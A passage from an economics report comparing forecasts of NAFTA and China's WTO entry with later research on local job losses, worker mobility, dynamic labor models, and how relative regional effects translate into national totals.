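The official study of China's entry into the WTO modeled the United States as a single region, so it contained no local predictions that later research could contradict. Stern and colleagues published NAFTA forecasts by state, but forecasts of small losses in each industry could not produce large local losses. Even if apparel employment had fallen by the 5 percent that Trela and Whalley forecast for output, a county with a fifth of its jobs in apparel would have lost only 1 percent of its employment. The most exposed quarter of counties actually lost 4 to 7 percent relative to the least exposed.

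Better methods for estimating local effects would not have made the official forecast for China accurate, because imports rose far more than it predicted. The official study covered only China's tariff cuts and predicted that imports would increase by $4.4 billion, or about $34 for each of roughly 130 million American jobs. At the rate that Autor and colleagues estimated, this would have lowered manufacturing employment in an average commuting zone by 0.02 percent of the working-age population, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Imports from China actually grew by $1,839 per worker between 2000 and 2007, which implies a fall of 1.1 percent. Even counting only the half of that growth that Autor and colleagues attribute to changes in China, the effect is more than 25 times as large as the forecast implied.

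Forecasts of small national effects from NAFTA have been much more accurate. McLaren and Hakobyan think the agreement's effect on the average worker was close to zero, and the national welfare studies they cite found a gain of at most 0.2 percent. The American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) describes the economic costs as far greater than many observers at the time would have imagined. That description is fair for the most exposed counties and is consistent with a national effect near zero.

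| Outcome | Forecast | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAFTA: average US wages | Mostly a rise of 0.01 to 0.6% | Effect on the average worker probably near zero (McLaren and Hakobyan) | Small national effect held up |
| NAFTA: US output or welfare | GDP unchanged or up by as much as 0.3% in most models | Welfare gain between zero and 0.2% | Small national effect held up |
| NAFTA: pay of the least educated in exposed places and industries | GAO warned of lower earnings for unskilled workers but gave no local figures | Wage growth up to 8 points lower by place and 16 by industry (McLaren and Hakobyan) | Direction right; no forecast of local size |
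| NAFTA: jobs in exposed places | State forecasts from Stern and colleagues, based on small industry changes; none by county in the survey | Employment 4 to 7% lower in the most exposed counties than in the least (Choi and colleagues) | Missing for counties; industry forecasts too small |
| China: average US wages | Change of less than 0.05% from China's tariff cuts | Comparisons between places cannot measure a national average | Not tested |
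| China: total US jobs | Loss of 607,000 by 2002 or 817,000 by 2010 (Scott) | Comparisons between places do not give a national total | Not tested |
| China: manufacturing jobs in exposed places | No local forecast in the official study; national apparel output down 1.2% | 4.2% fewer manufacturing jobs for each $1,000 of imports per worker (Autor and colleagues) | Missing locally; predicted import growth far too small |
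| China: wages in exposed places | No local forecast in the official study | Weekly earnings 0.76% lower for each $1,000 (Autor and colleagues) | Missing |
| China: people out of work in exposed places | Official model kept the labor force fully employed | Employment rate 0.77 points lower for each $1,000, and more people on disability benefits (Autor and colleagues) | Ruled out by assumption |

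## Worker mobility and the speed of adjustment

Job losses in exposed places would have done far less harm if the people who lost work had quickly found equally good jobs elsewhere. Whether workers find such jobs depends partly on their mobility, meaning whether they change place, industry or occupation. Mobility is distinct from the speed of adjustment, which is how long wages and employment take to recover.

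High mobility does not guarantee that workers' earnings recover quickly. In the invented furniture town that lost 2,000 of its 10,000 jobs, every displaced worker could leave within a year and still earn less for decades. A town's employment can also recover without benefiting the people who lost their jobs. If a hospital opens ten years later and hires 2,000 young adults, the town has 10,000 jobs again, but the furniture workers may have gained nothing.

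### What the static models assumed

The static CGE models behind many of the NAFTA forecasts treated workers as able to change industries without difficulty, and compared the economy only before and after adjustment. Their results were therefore not evidence about how easily workers could change industries or how long adjustment would take. Most of the models also treated the United States as a single labor market, so few addressed moves between regions.

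Artuc, Chaudhuri and McLaren (2010), in *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment*, observed that trade economists had usually assumed either perfect mobility between industries or none. If demand for furniture workers falls, perfect mobility means their pay falls no further than that of similar workers in other industries. With no mobility, furniture workers bear the whole fall in demand. Most workers can move with some difficulty, which neither assumption allows for.

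### Why economists expected workers to move

The optimists did have evidence. Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, studied how US states had recovered from local slumps since the Second World War. They measured each state's employment, unemployment and wages relative to the national average, then estimated what usually followed an unexpected fall in employment. For a fall of 1 percent, they found roughly this sequence:

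- The unemployment rate rose by up to 0.37 percentage points after two years and returned to normal after five to seven.
- Manufacturing wages fell by up to 0.4 percent after about six years and took around ten to recover.
- House prices fell by about 2 percent after four to five years, then recovered.
- Employment fell further, to about 1.7 percent below its old path, and never fully returned to it.

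Unemployment returned to normal while employment stayed low, so Blanchard and Katz concluded that workers had left the state. Lower wages brought in some new employers, but too few to replace the lost jobs. Cheaper housing offset much of the fall in pay, so people seemed to move more because they could not find work than because their wages bought less.

The results were similar when Blanchard and Katz looked only at job changes they could trace to defense contracts or to the nationwide growth or decline of a state's industries. This makes it more likely that they were measuring how states respond when employers need fewer workers. A trade economist in 1992 could reasonably have expected towns that lost factories to adjust in the same way.

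But the study is weaker evidence about displaced workers than it seems. Blanchard and Katz inferred migration from the part of the employment loss that unemployment and labor-force participation could not explain, so they could not tell whether more people had moved out of a state or fewer had moved in. A state's unemployment rate also returns to normal when its unemployed residents move away, whether or not they find work elsewhere. Blanchard and Katz noted that some people might have left the labor force for good. A worker who retired early because of a slump would stop lowering the participation rate once they reached the age when they would have retired anyway.

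Other research gave economists reason to doubt that factory workers would adjust as easily as the state averages suggested. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 study which found that workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn permanently less than similar workers who had not. A study from 2000, the year Congress voted on China's trade status, found that less-educated workers were unlikely to leave places in a downturn.

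### Workers who stayed in exposed places

Chinese import competition stopped intensifying around 2010. If exposed places had followed the pattern that Blanchard and Katz found, their employment rates would have returned to normal by about 2017. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that employment rates and income per person were still lower in the more exposed commuting zones in 2019.

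Autor and colleagues estimated that import competition reduced the share of adults working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. They attributed 86 percent of that loss, or about 1.3 points, to a fall in the overall employment rate. That fall would have been much smaller if workers had moved into other local industries or left in large numbers to find jobs elsewhere. In slides presented in 2021, they reported little change in population or non-manufacturing employment in the exposed zones.

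*The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary from the Stanford research center SCCEI, describes laid-off workers as going into long-term unemployment almost one for one. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the underlying study compared places and did not follow the workers who were laid off.

Lower prices for Chinese goods offset some of the damage. Autor and colleagues found that, even with a generous allowance for these lower prices, average real income had probably fallen in a substantial fraction of commuting zones. According to SCCEI, those zones held 6.3 percent of the US population. Income differences between zones were also much larger than standard trade models predict.

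Several things could explain why so few workers left. *Places versus people* lists a lack of money to move, ties to family and friends, and government benefits combined with cheaper local housing. Other places where factory workers might have looked for jobs were often losing factories too. Americans had also become less likely to leave states with weak job markets than in the period Blanchard and Katz studied.

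Less-educated Americans left coal-mining areas when coal production fell, and some studies find that they also move after mass layoffs. A forecaster should therefore not assume that every future shock will produce the low mobility seen after the China shock.

### Brazilian losses that grew over time

Brazil cut its tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, so economists have an unusually long record of how its regions adjusted. In *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017) compared regions whose industries had lost a lot of tariff protection with regions whose industries had lost little. The effect of the tariff cuts on regional earnings was three times as large after 20 years as after 10, although the difference in earnings should have shrunk if workers were gradually leaving low-wage regions.

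Barriers to moving can explain why a gap lasts but not why it grows. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute the growth to employers. Machinery and buildings wear out slowly, so firms in a struggling region may operate for years before deciding not to replace them. As some firms close, the region also becomes less attractive to others that benefited from being near them. Demand for workers can therefore keep falling long after the last tariff cut.

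These figures cover formal jobs, which employers register with the government. In an earlier draft, Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found that many people in the hardest-hit regions were out of work for years but eventually found informal jobs, which usually lack legal protections and benefits. The tariff cuts did not change the size of the working-age population in those regions. Counting only formal jobs would therefore overstate how many people still had no work after 20 years, though it correctly shows that good jobs had not come back.

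Brazil's large informal sector makes it a poor guide to the size of American losses. But its experience shows that regions may not recover with time alone, and that an evaluation that ends after five or ten years may miss part of the damage.

### Places that recovered and workers who did not

Most studies of local labor markets compare a place's residents in one year with its residents in another, so they can't distinguish a recovery among displaced workers from the arrival of new people. *Places versus people*, by Autor, Dorn, Gordon Hanson, Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, instead uses employers' records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The records show whether someone who worked in a factory in 2000 later had a job in the same commuting zone, had a job in another zone, or had no job.

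The table shows their estimates for a zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average, a large but not extreme difference. The job figures are per 100 working-age residents in 2000.

| Difference from a zone with average exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

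By 2019, exposed zones had gained more jobs than they had lost, but a smaller share of their residents had work. This was possible because the population grew. Suppose two zones each had 100,000 working-age residents in 2000, and the less exposed one still had that many in 2019, with 70,000 employed. By these estimates, the exposed zone would have about 72,100 jobs and an employment rate of 69 percent in 2019. It would therefore have roughly 104,500 working-age residents, an increase close to the 3 to 5 percent population growth that Autor and colleagues estimated.

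This also explains why the 2021 study found no recovery. It measured jobs relative to the current population, so the rate rose only if jobs grew faster than the population. The 1-point fall in 2019 is less certain than the 1.4-point fall in 2010 because it is no longer statistically significant.

New workers filled most of the new jobs. Many had been under 18 in 2000, and others were adults, often immigrants, with no earlier job in the data. Those who gained employment were disproportionately women, college graduates, US-born Hispanics and immigrants from Asia. Former factory workers accounted for only about 6 percent of the growth in jobs outside manufacturing.

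Most of the job growth was in health care, education, shops and restaurants. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs in the lowest-paid third of the national earnings distribution, and only 6 percent was in the highest-paid third. Autor and colleagues suggest that aging residents who stayed in exposed places brought in Social Security and Medicare money, which paid for local health care. Their explanation fits the pattern of hiring, but they did not test it.

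Migration between zones did not work as economists had expected. By 2019, fewer workers had left the exposed zone for a job in another zone than had left an average zone, a difference of 0.29 per 100 initial residents. Arrivals from other zones were also lower, by 0.58 per 100. On balance, these moves reduced local employment, as the older theory predicts, but only because fewer people came. That does little to help a worker already in a shrinking town who cannot find a job.

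Factories also hired fewer young people, which accounted for more than half of the manufacturing jobs lost by 2019. This gives some support to Arnold's expectation that attrition would account for part of any decline. But much of any workforce turns over in 19 years, and a comparison of 2000 with 2019 misses temporary losses. Someone who lost a factory job in 2003, spent four years out of work and then found another factory job nearby would appear not to have moved.

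Autor and colleagues also looked separately at people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. For every 1,000 of them in the exposed zone, the differences from an average zone in 2019 were:

- 12 fewer still worked in manufacturing in the same zone.
- 25 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.
- 16 fewer worked in another zone.

Together, these figures imply that about 3 fewer of every 1,000 had a job, down from almost 10 fewer in 2010. On average, most of the fall in these workers' employment had reversed by 2019, although Autor and colleagues describe it as permanent. The lasting damage was to the kind of work they had, as they were less likely to move into well-paid jobs and industries and more likely to drop out of them.

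Even the recovery in employment may partly result from whom the study counted. It dropped people from its sample at 65, so by 2019 the sample contained nobody who had been over 45 in 2000. Older workers who never found another job would have reduced the employment figures in 2010 but not in 2019.

### Low earners who moved without recovering

The losses were very uneven. *Places versus people* divides the factory workers of 2000 into three groups by pay. Employment fell sharply in the lowest-paid group, mainly because fewer of them moved up into well-paid jobs. The middle group also lost employment and was more likely to fall into low-paid work. Even those in this group who kept factory jobs had less chance of a large raise. The best-paid group had fewer jobs during the first decade but had almost caught up by 2019.

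*Trade Adjustment* (2014), an earlier study by Autor, Dorn and colleagues, found a similar division by tracking workers by industry instead of by place. It used earnings records from 1992 to 2007 for people who had worked in manufacturing in 1991. Those whose industries later faced more competition from China earned less in total over the period than otherwise similar workers. They also spent less time with their original employer and were more likely to receive disability benefits.

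Low-wage workers and recent hires lost the most. They changed jobs often, but *Trade Adjustment* shows that they mostly moved from one manufacturing industry to another, where they could face Chinese competition again. A sewing-machine operator might move from a clothing factory to a toy factory and lose that job a few years later. High-wage workers could change employers with little loss of earnings and were more likely to leave manufacturing when they lost a job.

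The low-wage workers changed jobs often, but this did little for their earnings because their next job was often as vulnerable as the last. A forecast that uses job changes as evidence of adjustment would therefore be too optimistic about the workers who lost most. High national turnover is even weaker evidence that displaced workers will do well, because enormous numbers of job changes occur in the US in a normal year.

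### Putting a price on moving

Dynamic models replace free movement with a choice that workers make again every period. Artuc and colleagues assume that a worker now in industry *i* compares every industry *j*, including the current one, and chooses the one with the highest

*β × Vⱼ − Cᵢⱼ + eⱼ*

*Vⱼ* is what the worker expects to gain over a lifetime from being in industry *j* next year, and *β* is a number slightly below 1 that gives less weight to the future. *Cᵢⱼ* is the mobility cost, which is zero for staying. The last term, *eⱼ*, is a random taste that stands for everything personal that makes a move more or less attractive this year, such as a spouse's new job in another city or a dislike of the current boss.

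With a standard assumption about how these tastes vary, the share of workers who move from *i* to *j* is

*exp[(βVⱼ − Cᵢⱼ) ÷ ν] ÷ sum over all industries k of exp[(βVₖ − Cᵢₖ) ÷ ν]*

where *ν* measures how much tastes differ between people and from year to year. When *ν* is small, workers respond strongly to differences in pay. When it is large, personal reasons dominate, and many people change industries even if they don't earn more by doing so. This allows the model to match an important fact about real labor markets. Every year, many workers go from furniture to machinery while many others go in the opposite direction, so total moves greatly exceed the net change in either industry.

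A small example shows what the cost does. Suppose that after a tariff cut, a machinery job is worth one year's pay more than a furniture job over the rest of a career. Let *ν* equal 2, also measured in years of pay. With only two industries, the share of furniture workers who leave each year is

*1 ÷ (1 + exp[(cost − 1) ÷ 2])*

If nobody moves back, three different mobility costs give these results:

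| Mobility cost, in years of pay | Share who leave each year | Share gone after 10 years | Years until half have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 96% | 2 |
| 6 | 8% | 55% | 9 |
| 9 | 2% | 17% | 38 |

The cost of moving therefore determines both how many people move and how long the adjustment takes. If it rises from three years of pay to six, half the workers take about four times as long to leave. At nine, most of today's workers would retire before they moved, and the industry would shrink mainly because fewer young people joined it. Static models with free movement roughly assume that both the cost and the differences in taste are zero, so everyone leaves at once unless wages change enough to make them stay.

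The example keeps machinery's advantage fixed. In the full model it changes as people move, because furniture makers have to pay more once fewer people want to work for them, while newcomers hold down wages in machinery. Workers can also plan ahead, and a companion paper, *Trade Shocks and Labor Adjustment Theory* by Cameron, Chaudhuri and McLaren, shows that some will leave an industry before its tariff falls. It also shows that pay differences between industries or places can last indefinitely, so a lasting wage gap does not prove that adjustment is unfinished.

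### How large is the mobility cost?

Artuc and colleagues estimated the cost from a large government survey that records people's industries and earnings. If pay in one industry rises and few workers move there, the estimated cost is high. They found an average cost of more than six times average annual pay and a *ν* of nearly 2, close to the middle row of the table.

The estimate of six years' wages is the average cost of all possible changes of industry in a year, including those that almost nobody would consider. People who do move usually have a strong personal reason, so their real cost is much lower. *A Survey of Empirical Models of Labor Transitions Following Trade Liberalization* also points out that economists estimate these costs without measuring them directly. If employers in growing industries refuse to hire former furniture workers, the model will count this as a cost of moving,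 although retraining grants and help with moving expenses would not remove it.

When Artuc and colleagues simulated a trade liberalization, wages in the affected industries changed sharply and workers moved slowly. Yet everyone gained over their lifetime, including those who started in the industry that lost protection. Personal circumstances change so often that most workers expect to move at some point anyway, so even someone who stays in the furniture industry this year benefits from the chance to take a better-paid job later.

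This usefully corrects the idea that a worker's loss equals the fall in pay in their current industry, but only if workers in shrinking industries have a realistic chance of reaching better jobs. Evidence from the China shock suggests that low-paid factory workers had less chance of doing so than others, and that import competition reduced their chances further. Using an average mobility cost can make the outcome look good for everyone when it was good only for workers who could move easily.

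### A dynamic model of the China shock

Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, added this kind of choice to a trade model of the world economy. They divided the United States into more than a thousand labor markets, each one industry in one state. Households could stop working or move between industries and states, but they faced obstacles to moving. Unlike the static models, this one let forecasters project employment over time in each part of the country.

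"Trade and Labor Market Dynamics" (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro, 2019) estimates that competition from China eliminated about 550,000 US manufacturing jobs, or 16 percent of the decline between 2000 and 2007. The country as a whole gained, but the effects on welfare and employment, and the cost of the transition, differed between labor markets.

The results depended heavily on the details of the model. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trade on Labor Market Dynamics* (Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro 2015), estimated a loss of about 1 million jobs, almost twice as many as the later version. It also estimated a gain in US welfare of 6.7 percent in the long run but only 0.2 percent in the short run. A static model that reported only the long-run figure would have missed how small the gain was in the first years.

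*Places versus people* uses worker records to show that people in exposed zones became less likely to take a job elsewhere. The model by Caliendo and colleagues, by contrast, treats moving between places as an important way for workers to adjust. Such models also rarely include young adults and immigrants choosing their first American job, who accounted for most of the actual adjustment. A model can therefore predict roughly how many jobs a place will have and still be wrong about who will hold them.

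### Wages that cannot fall

In the Caliendo model, people who are not working have chosen to stay at home because the pay on offer is too low. Such choices can explain some of the fall in employment, but they fit poorly with the rise in unemployment in exposed places. In a 2022 presentation, Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vasquez noted that these choices could account for the whole fall in employment only if people were extremely sensitive to pay.

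*Trade with Nominal Rigidities* (Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez, 2026) added a limit on how far wages can fall each year. Employers rarely cut the dollar amount of people's pay, even when they need fewer workers. Suppose pay in the furniture town must fall 6 percent for everyone to keep a job, but can fall only 2 percent a year. If every 1 percent of excess pay eliminates 1 percent of jobs, about 4 percent of workers are unemployed in the first year, 2 percent in the second and almost none in the third. The unemployed are willing to work for lower pay but can't find jobs.

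With this change, the model produced increases in unemployment and falls in participation that matched the estimates from commuting zones. Most states still gained from trade with China on average, including many that had higher unemployment for a time. But the limit on wage cuts reduced the total US gain to about a third of what it was in the same model with flexible wages.

The size of that reduction changed between versions of the study. In 2020, Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues also put it at about two-thirds and found that the wage limit turned gains into losses in 18 states. In a later version, Rodríguez-Clare and Vasquez (2022) put it at only one-fourth, with seven states losing. The direction of the effect seems solid because it is the same in all three versions, but its size is much less certain than any one version would suggest.

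Slow wage cuts also cannot explain why employment rates in exposed places were still low nine years after Chinese competition had stopped growing. In the example, unemployment disappears after three years because wages eventually fall far enough. This is consistent with one finding in the worker records, that exposed factory workers were more likely to be out of work in the early years but the difference had nearly disappeared by 2019. A model with temporary unemployment would have improved on the original forecasts, but it would still have predicted too early a recovery.

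## Local losses and national totals

Most forecasts published national averages, which hid heavy losses in some towns. Economists later measured how much worse exposed places did than other places. Many readers, and some of the economists themselves, turned those differences into a count of jobs lost nationwide, although doing so requires assumptions that the local data don't supply.

### How averages hid the losses

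The furniture-making commuting zone of North Hickory, North Carolina, had about 378,000 residents in 2000. Autor and colleagues estimated in 2021 that Chinese competition had lowered its income per person by about 5 percent relative to the national average by 2019. But only about one American in 750 lived there, so a loss of that size lowers national income by less than one cent per $100. A forecaster could have predicted the loss exactly and included it in a national average, and readers still could not have detected it in the published figure.

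Comparisons with normal job turnover also hid losses. Gordon Hanson, one of the economists who studied the China shock, told Planet Money that the US creates and destroys millions of jobs every year. Economists had therefore thought the country could move a couple of million factory workers into other sectors, according to Georgia Public Broadcasting. Arnold had similarly compared NAFTA's job shifts with ordinary dismissals.

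The jobs were lost in places that were poorly equipped to replace them. In 2000, 33 of the 38 most exposed commuting zones had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing. In 33 of the 38, fewer than a fifth of working-age residents had a college degree.

### Why relative effects do not add up

Suppose a country has two regions with 100,000 jobs each. One competes with Chinese goods and the other does not. An economist compares them and finds that imports reduced employment in the exposed region by 4 percentage points relative to the sheltered one. Every row of this table fits that finding:

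| | Effect on jobs in the exposed region | Effect on jobs in the sheltered region | Difference | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large national loss | −5,000 | −1,000 | −4,000 | −6,000 |
| Smaller national loss | −4,000 | 0 | −4,000 | −4,000 |
| No national change | −2,000 | +2,000 | −4,000 | 0 |
| National gain | −1,000 | +3,000 | −4,000 | +2,000 |

The economist has measured only the difference. In general,

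*effect on a place = national part + relative effect × the place's exposure*

The national part is the effect that trade with China had on every place alike. It could be positive if cheaper goods leave households with more to spend or cheaper parts lower firms' costs, or negative if laid-off workers buy less from companies across the country. Subtracting one place's outcome from another's removes the national part, a problem economists sometimes call the missing intercept. Multiplying the relative effect by the country's average exposure therefore assumes that the national part is zero, as in the table's second row.

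*You Autor Know* (2025), a critique from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that small gains in a few very large commuting zones could outweigh large losses in many small ones. Autor and colleagues had already accepted the general point in 2021, when they wrote that their method identifies relative effects and does not show whether trade reduced manufacturing employment nationally.

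### Job totals from 560,000 to 2.4 million

*Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to estimate a national total. It gives three figures for the jobs lost to growing Chinese competition between 1999 and 2011.

| What the estimate covers | Jobs lost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers that compete with Chinese imports | 560,000 | Their suppliers, changes in spending, new jobs in other industries |
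| Those manufacturers and their suppliers | 1.98 million | Changes in spending, new jobs in other industries |
| Employment in commuting zones | 2.37 million | Suppliers in other zones, effects that reach the whole country |

The first total, 560,000 jobs, comes from comparing employment in 392 manufacturing industries where Chinese imports grew by different amounts. That loss was about a tenth of the fall in manufacturing employment, from 17.2 million to 11.4 million.

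The second total adds jobs lost at companies that sell to the affected manufacturers. Iron ore mines, for example, sell 83 percent of their output to manufacturers, mostly steel mills, so they lose business when imports replace American steel. Acemoglu and colleagues used a table of what each industry buys from the others to trace these losses through suppliers, their suppliers and so on. About half of the 1.98 million jobs in this total were outside manufacturing. The total falls to 1.27 million when the calculation allows for different trends in broad branches of manufacturing.

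The third total comes from comparing commuting zones:

1. An extra percentage point of import exposure lowered a zone's employment rate by 1.70 percentage points relative to other zones.
2. Average exposure rose by 1.21 points.
3. Acemoglu and colleagues attributed 56 percent of the growth in imports to changes in China, and left out the rest.

Multiplying these gives

*1.70 × 1.21 × 0.56 ≈ 1.15 percent of the working-age population*

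The researchers' own zone-by-zone total was 2.37 million lost jobs. This total assumes that a zone with no exposure neither gained nor lost jobs because of China. The industry estimates rest on a similar assumption about industries that faced no new competition.

Acemoglu and colleagues tried to justify the step from local losses to a national total. Few people moved between zones, so they reasoned that most new jobs for displaced workers should appear nearby, in industries that did not compete with China. They found almost no such growth. They suggested that laid-off workers spent less locally, which cancelled out any new hiring.

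This evidence is useful but imprecise. The estimated effect on local services and other industries that do not trade across regions was close to zero, with a standard error of 0.57. The usual margin of error therefore includes a gain large enough to replace about two-thirds of the jobs lost in exposed industries.

They regard their totals as conservative because each method misses some losses, but the methods also miss possible gains. In a footnote, they acknowledge that when an industry shrinks in one zone, others may expand elsewhere in the country. They also acknowledge that cheaper imports could increase spending, though they expect this effect to be minor. A gain of 1.8 percent across roughly 130 million American jobs would offset the 2.37 million losses, and a gain of 0.9 percent would offset half of them.

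### Exports, cheaper parts and services

Feenstra, Ma and Xu (2019) estimated the jobs created by American exports alongside those lost to Chinese imports. Export growth replaced almost all the lost jobs when they compared industries, and gains and losses roughly balanced when they compared regions from 1991 to 2011, according to AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025). The estimates are imprecise, however.

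The job gains from exports also don't measure the effect of trade with China alone. They came from exports to all countries, and Autor and colleagues report that Feenstra, Ma and Xu found no effect on manufacturing jobs from exports to China itself. Between 2000 and 2012, US manufacturing imports from China grew by about four times as much as exports to it. If American companies would have sold as much to Canada and Europe anyway, those export jobs mean that trade as a whole was less harmful, but they do not reduce the number of jobs lost to China.

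Cheaper parts and materials are a more direct result of trade with China. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *Re-examining the Effects of Trading with China on Local Labor Markets*, separated imports that American companies use in production from total imports. A company that buys cheaper Chinese computers can expand even if an American computer maker closes. They found that trade with China increased local employment and real wages overall, mainly because of hiring outside manufacturing.

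Stanford SCCEI's *The Implications of Trade with China on U.S. Labor and Wages* summarizes research by Wang and colleagues, reporting a net employment gain of 1.27 percent a year and higher real wages for 75 percent of workers. But Wang and colleagues compared regions, so their result, like the estimates of job losses, omits the national part of the effect. Total US employment grew by only 0.9 percent a year from 2000 to 2007. If the national effect were 1.27 percent a year, employment would have fallen steadily over that period without trade with China, which is hard to believe. Their study is better evidence that earlier estimates left out an important benefit than it is of the national total.

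According to AEI, Bloom and co-authors (2024) found that growth outside manufacturing more than made up for factory losses within exposed commuting zones. They also thought the factory losses were smaller than Autor and colleagues had estimated. The underlying employment data are more reliable in years when the government conducts its economic census. Using only census years reduced the estimated effect on manufacturing by 38 percent, and looking only at 1997 to 2007 reduced it by 58 percent.

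Autor and colleagues did not find the same average growth in other jobs, but they did confirm an earlier finding by Bloom and co-authors about where the losses lasted. New jobs eventually more than replaced those lost to imports in zones with many educated residents, while the losses persisted in zones with few. This pattern makes a small national effect more plausible, but it also means the recovery was weakest in many of the places that most needed it.

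Several other corrections point to smaller losses. AEI reports that two improvements by Borusyak and colleagues cut the estimated effect on manufacturing jobs by 55 percent. Goods shipped from China can contain American parts, so Jakubik and Stolzenburg (2020) counted only the value added outside the United States. In their data, the difference in job losses between typical zones was also about 55 percent smaller than in the original study. These corrections may overlap, so their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

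### Where the 59 percent figure comes from

*‘The gains will be substantial’* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article comparing AI with the China shock, reported the widely repeated figure that China's rise accounted for 59.3 percent of all US manufacturing job losses from 2001 to 2019, "about 4 million jobs". SCCEI's summary of the 2021 study by Autor and colleagues had already described the same percentage as a share of all manufacturing job losses.

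The figure does come from that study, in which Autor and colleagues calculated it as follows:

- An extra percentage point of import exposure lowered the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs by 1.79 points relative to other zones.
- Average exposure rose by 0.89 points per decade, so the implied fall was 1.79 × 0.89, or 1.59 points.
- The actual fall was 2.68 points, and 1.59 is 59.3 percent of 2.68.

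The calculation therefore applies a relative effect to the whole country, despite the warning elsewhere in the study. With census data instead of employers' records, the result was 50.9 percent. Autor and colleagues use the midpoint of the two results, 55 percent, in the study's summary.

The 59.3 percent figure includes import growth caused by American demand, which Acemoglu and colleagues had excluded. If 56 percent of the import growth came from changes in China, as in their study, the figure would fall to about 33 percent.

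The figure is a share of the fall in the ratio of manufacturing employment to population, not a share of jobs lost, and that ratio also falls when the population grows. Suppose a zone has 100,000 working-age residents and 10,000 factory jobs. If its working-age population grows by 14 percent, roughly the average from 2000 to 2019, and the number of factory jobs stays the same, the ratio drops from 10 percent to 8.8 percent.

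The Fortune article does not make clear whether the 4 million jobs are all the manufacturing losses or only those attributed to China. If they are only those attributed to China, the number is too high even if the method is correct. A 1.59-point fall, applied to a working-age population of about 200 million, is roughly 3.2 million jobs, and some of those are jobs that would have been added as the population grew.

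Differences between commuting zones imply that imports from China account for 51 to 59 percent of the fall in the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing, if places with no exposure were unaffected and all the growth in imports came from changes in China. GPB reports that the first studies by Autor and colleagues attributed about a quarter of the manufacturing jobs lost between 1990 and 2007 to trade with China. The later studies measured exposure differently, dividing imports by the size of the American market for each product instead of by the number of workers. AEI complains that the economists gave little justification for this change, which made the estimated effects much larger.

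### Gains for consumers and losses for some places

Jobs are only part of the national effect, since nearly everyone buys imported goods. Jaravel and Sager (2019) estimated that consumer prices fell by 1.4 percent for each extra percentage point of import exposure. Autor and colleagues multiplied this by the average rise in exposure, 0.89 points, and got a price reduction of 1.25 percent. That is worth about $750 a year to a family that spends $60,000 a year.

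This figure may be too high. A study of Britain found effects about half as large. Jaravel and Sager's estimate also comes from comparing larger and smaller increases in imports, so it may not apply directly to the whole country. But the gains seem to have reached both rich and poor households, since Borusyak and Jaravel (2021) found that imports made up about the same share of spending at all income levels.

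Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2017) used a model of the whole economy to estimate the national effects that local comparisons leave out. They calculated how much Chinese productivity must have grown in each industry to produce the observed rise in US imports, then solved the model with and without that growth. Workers in the model could not leave their region and could change industries only with some difficulty. The growth raised real income by 0.22 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points across commuting zones. If the effects followed a bell curve, about a quarter of zones would have lost income.

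The average depends on the model. Caliendo and colleagues' dynamic model gave nearly the same average gain, but Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito (2019) estimated an average loss of 0.35 percent. They assumed that trade between American regions is costly and that industries become less productive as they shrink, so losses in one place could spread to its neighbors. Autor and colleagues found only weak evidence of such spillovers in the data. According to AEI, Huang and co-authors studied six decades of trade and also found that China's growth made the United States better off overall.

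The models agree less well with the data on how unevenly incomes changed. Autor and colleagues estimated a standard deviation of 1.22 percentage points across zones, four times as large as in Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi's model. They then added different average gains to the local differences and counted the zones that still lost income:

| Assumed gain for every zone | Zones that lost income | Share of US population |
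|---|---|---|
| 0.22 percent | 223 | 32.8% |
| 0.44 percent | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25 percent | 82 | 6.3% |

Between one in 16 and one in three Americans therefore lived in a place that lost income overall. The range is wide because it depends on the national gain, which comparisons between zones cannot measure. The last row counts only the fall in prices as the national effect, so it assumes that trade with China did not change average money income. The local income effects are also uncertain, as they fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

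### Did the jobs disappear or move?

The economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argued in a 2025 Wall Street Journal op-ed that trade with China mainly moved jobs between regions. *Expect an AI Shock to Change the Job Market, Not Destroy It* (Pethokoukis, 2025) summarizes their case that consumers gained substantially from Chinese imports and that automation was the main cause of lost manufacturing jobs. Heckman and Fang accept that exposed towns suffered, but they write that "treating the China shock as a verdict on national employment is a mistake".

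Some research suggests that local job losses from trade may overstate the national loss. Magyari (2017) compared manufacturing companies instead of places and found that from 1997 to 2007, those more exposed to Chinese imports added more manufacturing jobs than others, or cut fewer. Cheaper imports lowered their costs, and the companies moved work to plants in industries that faced less competition. If those plants were in other commuting zones, a study comparing zones could find large local losses even if the companies were hiring overall. The national employment rate barely changed between 2001 and 2019, although no one knows what it would have been without trade with China.

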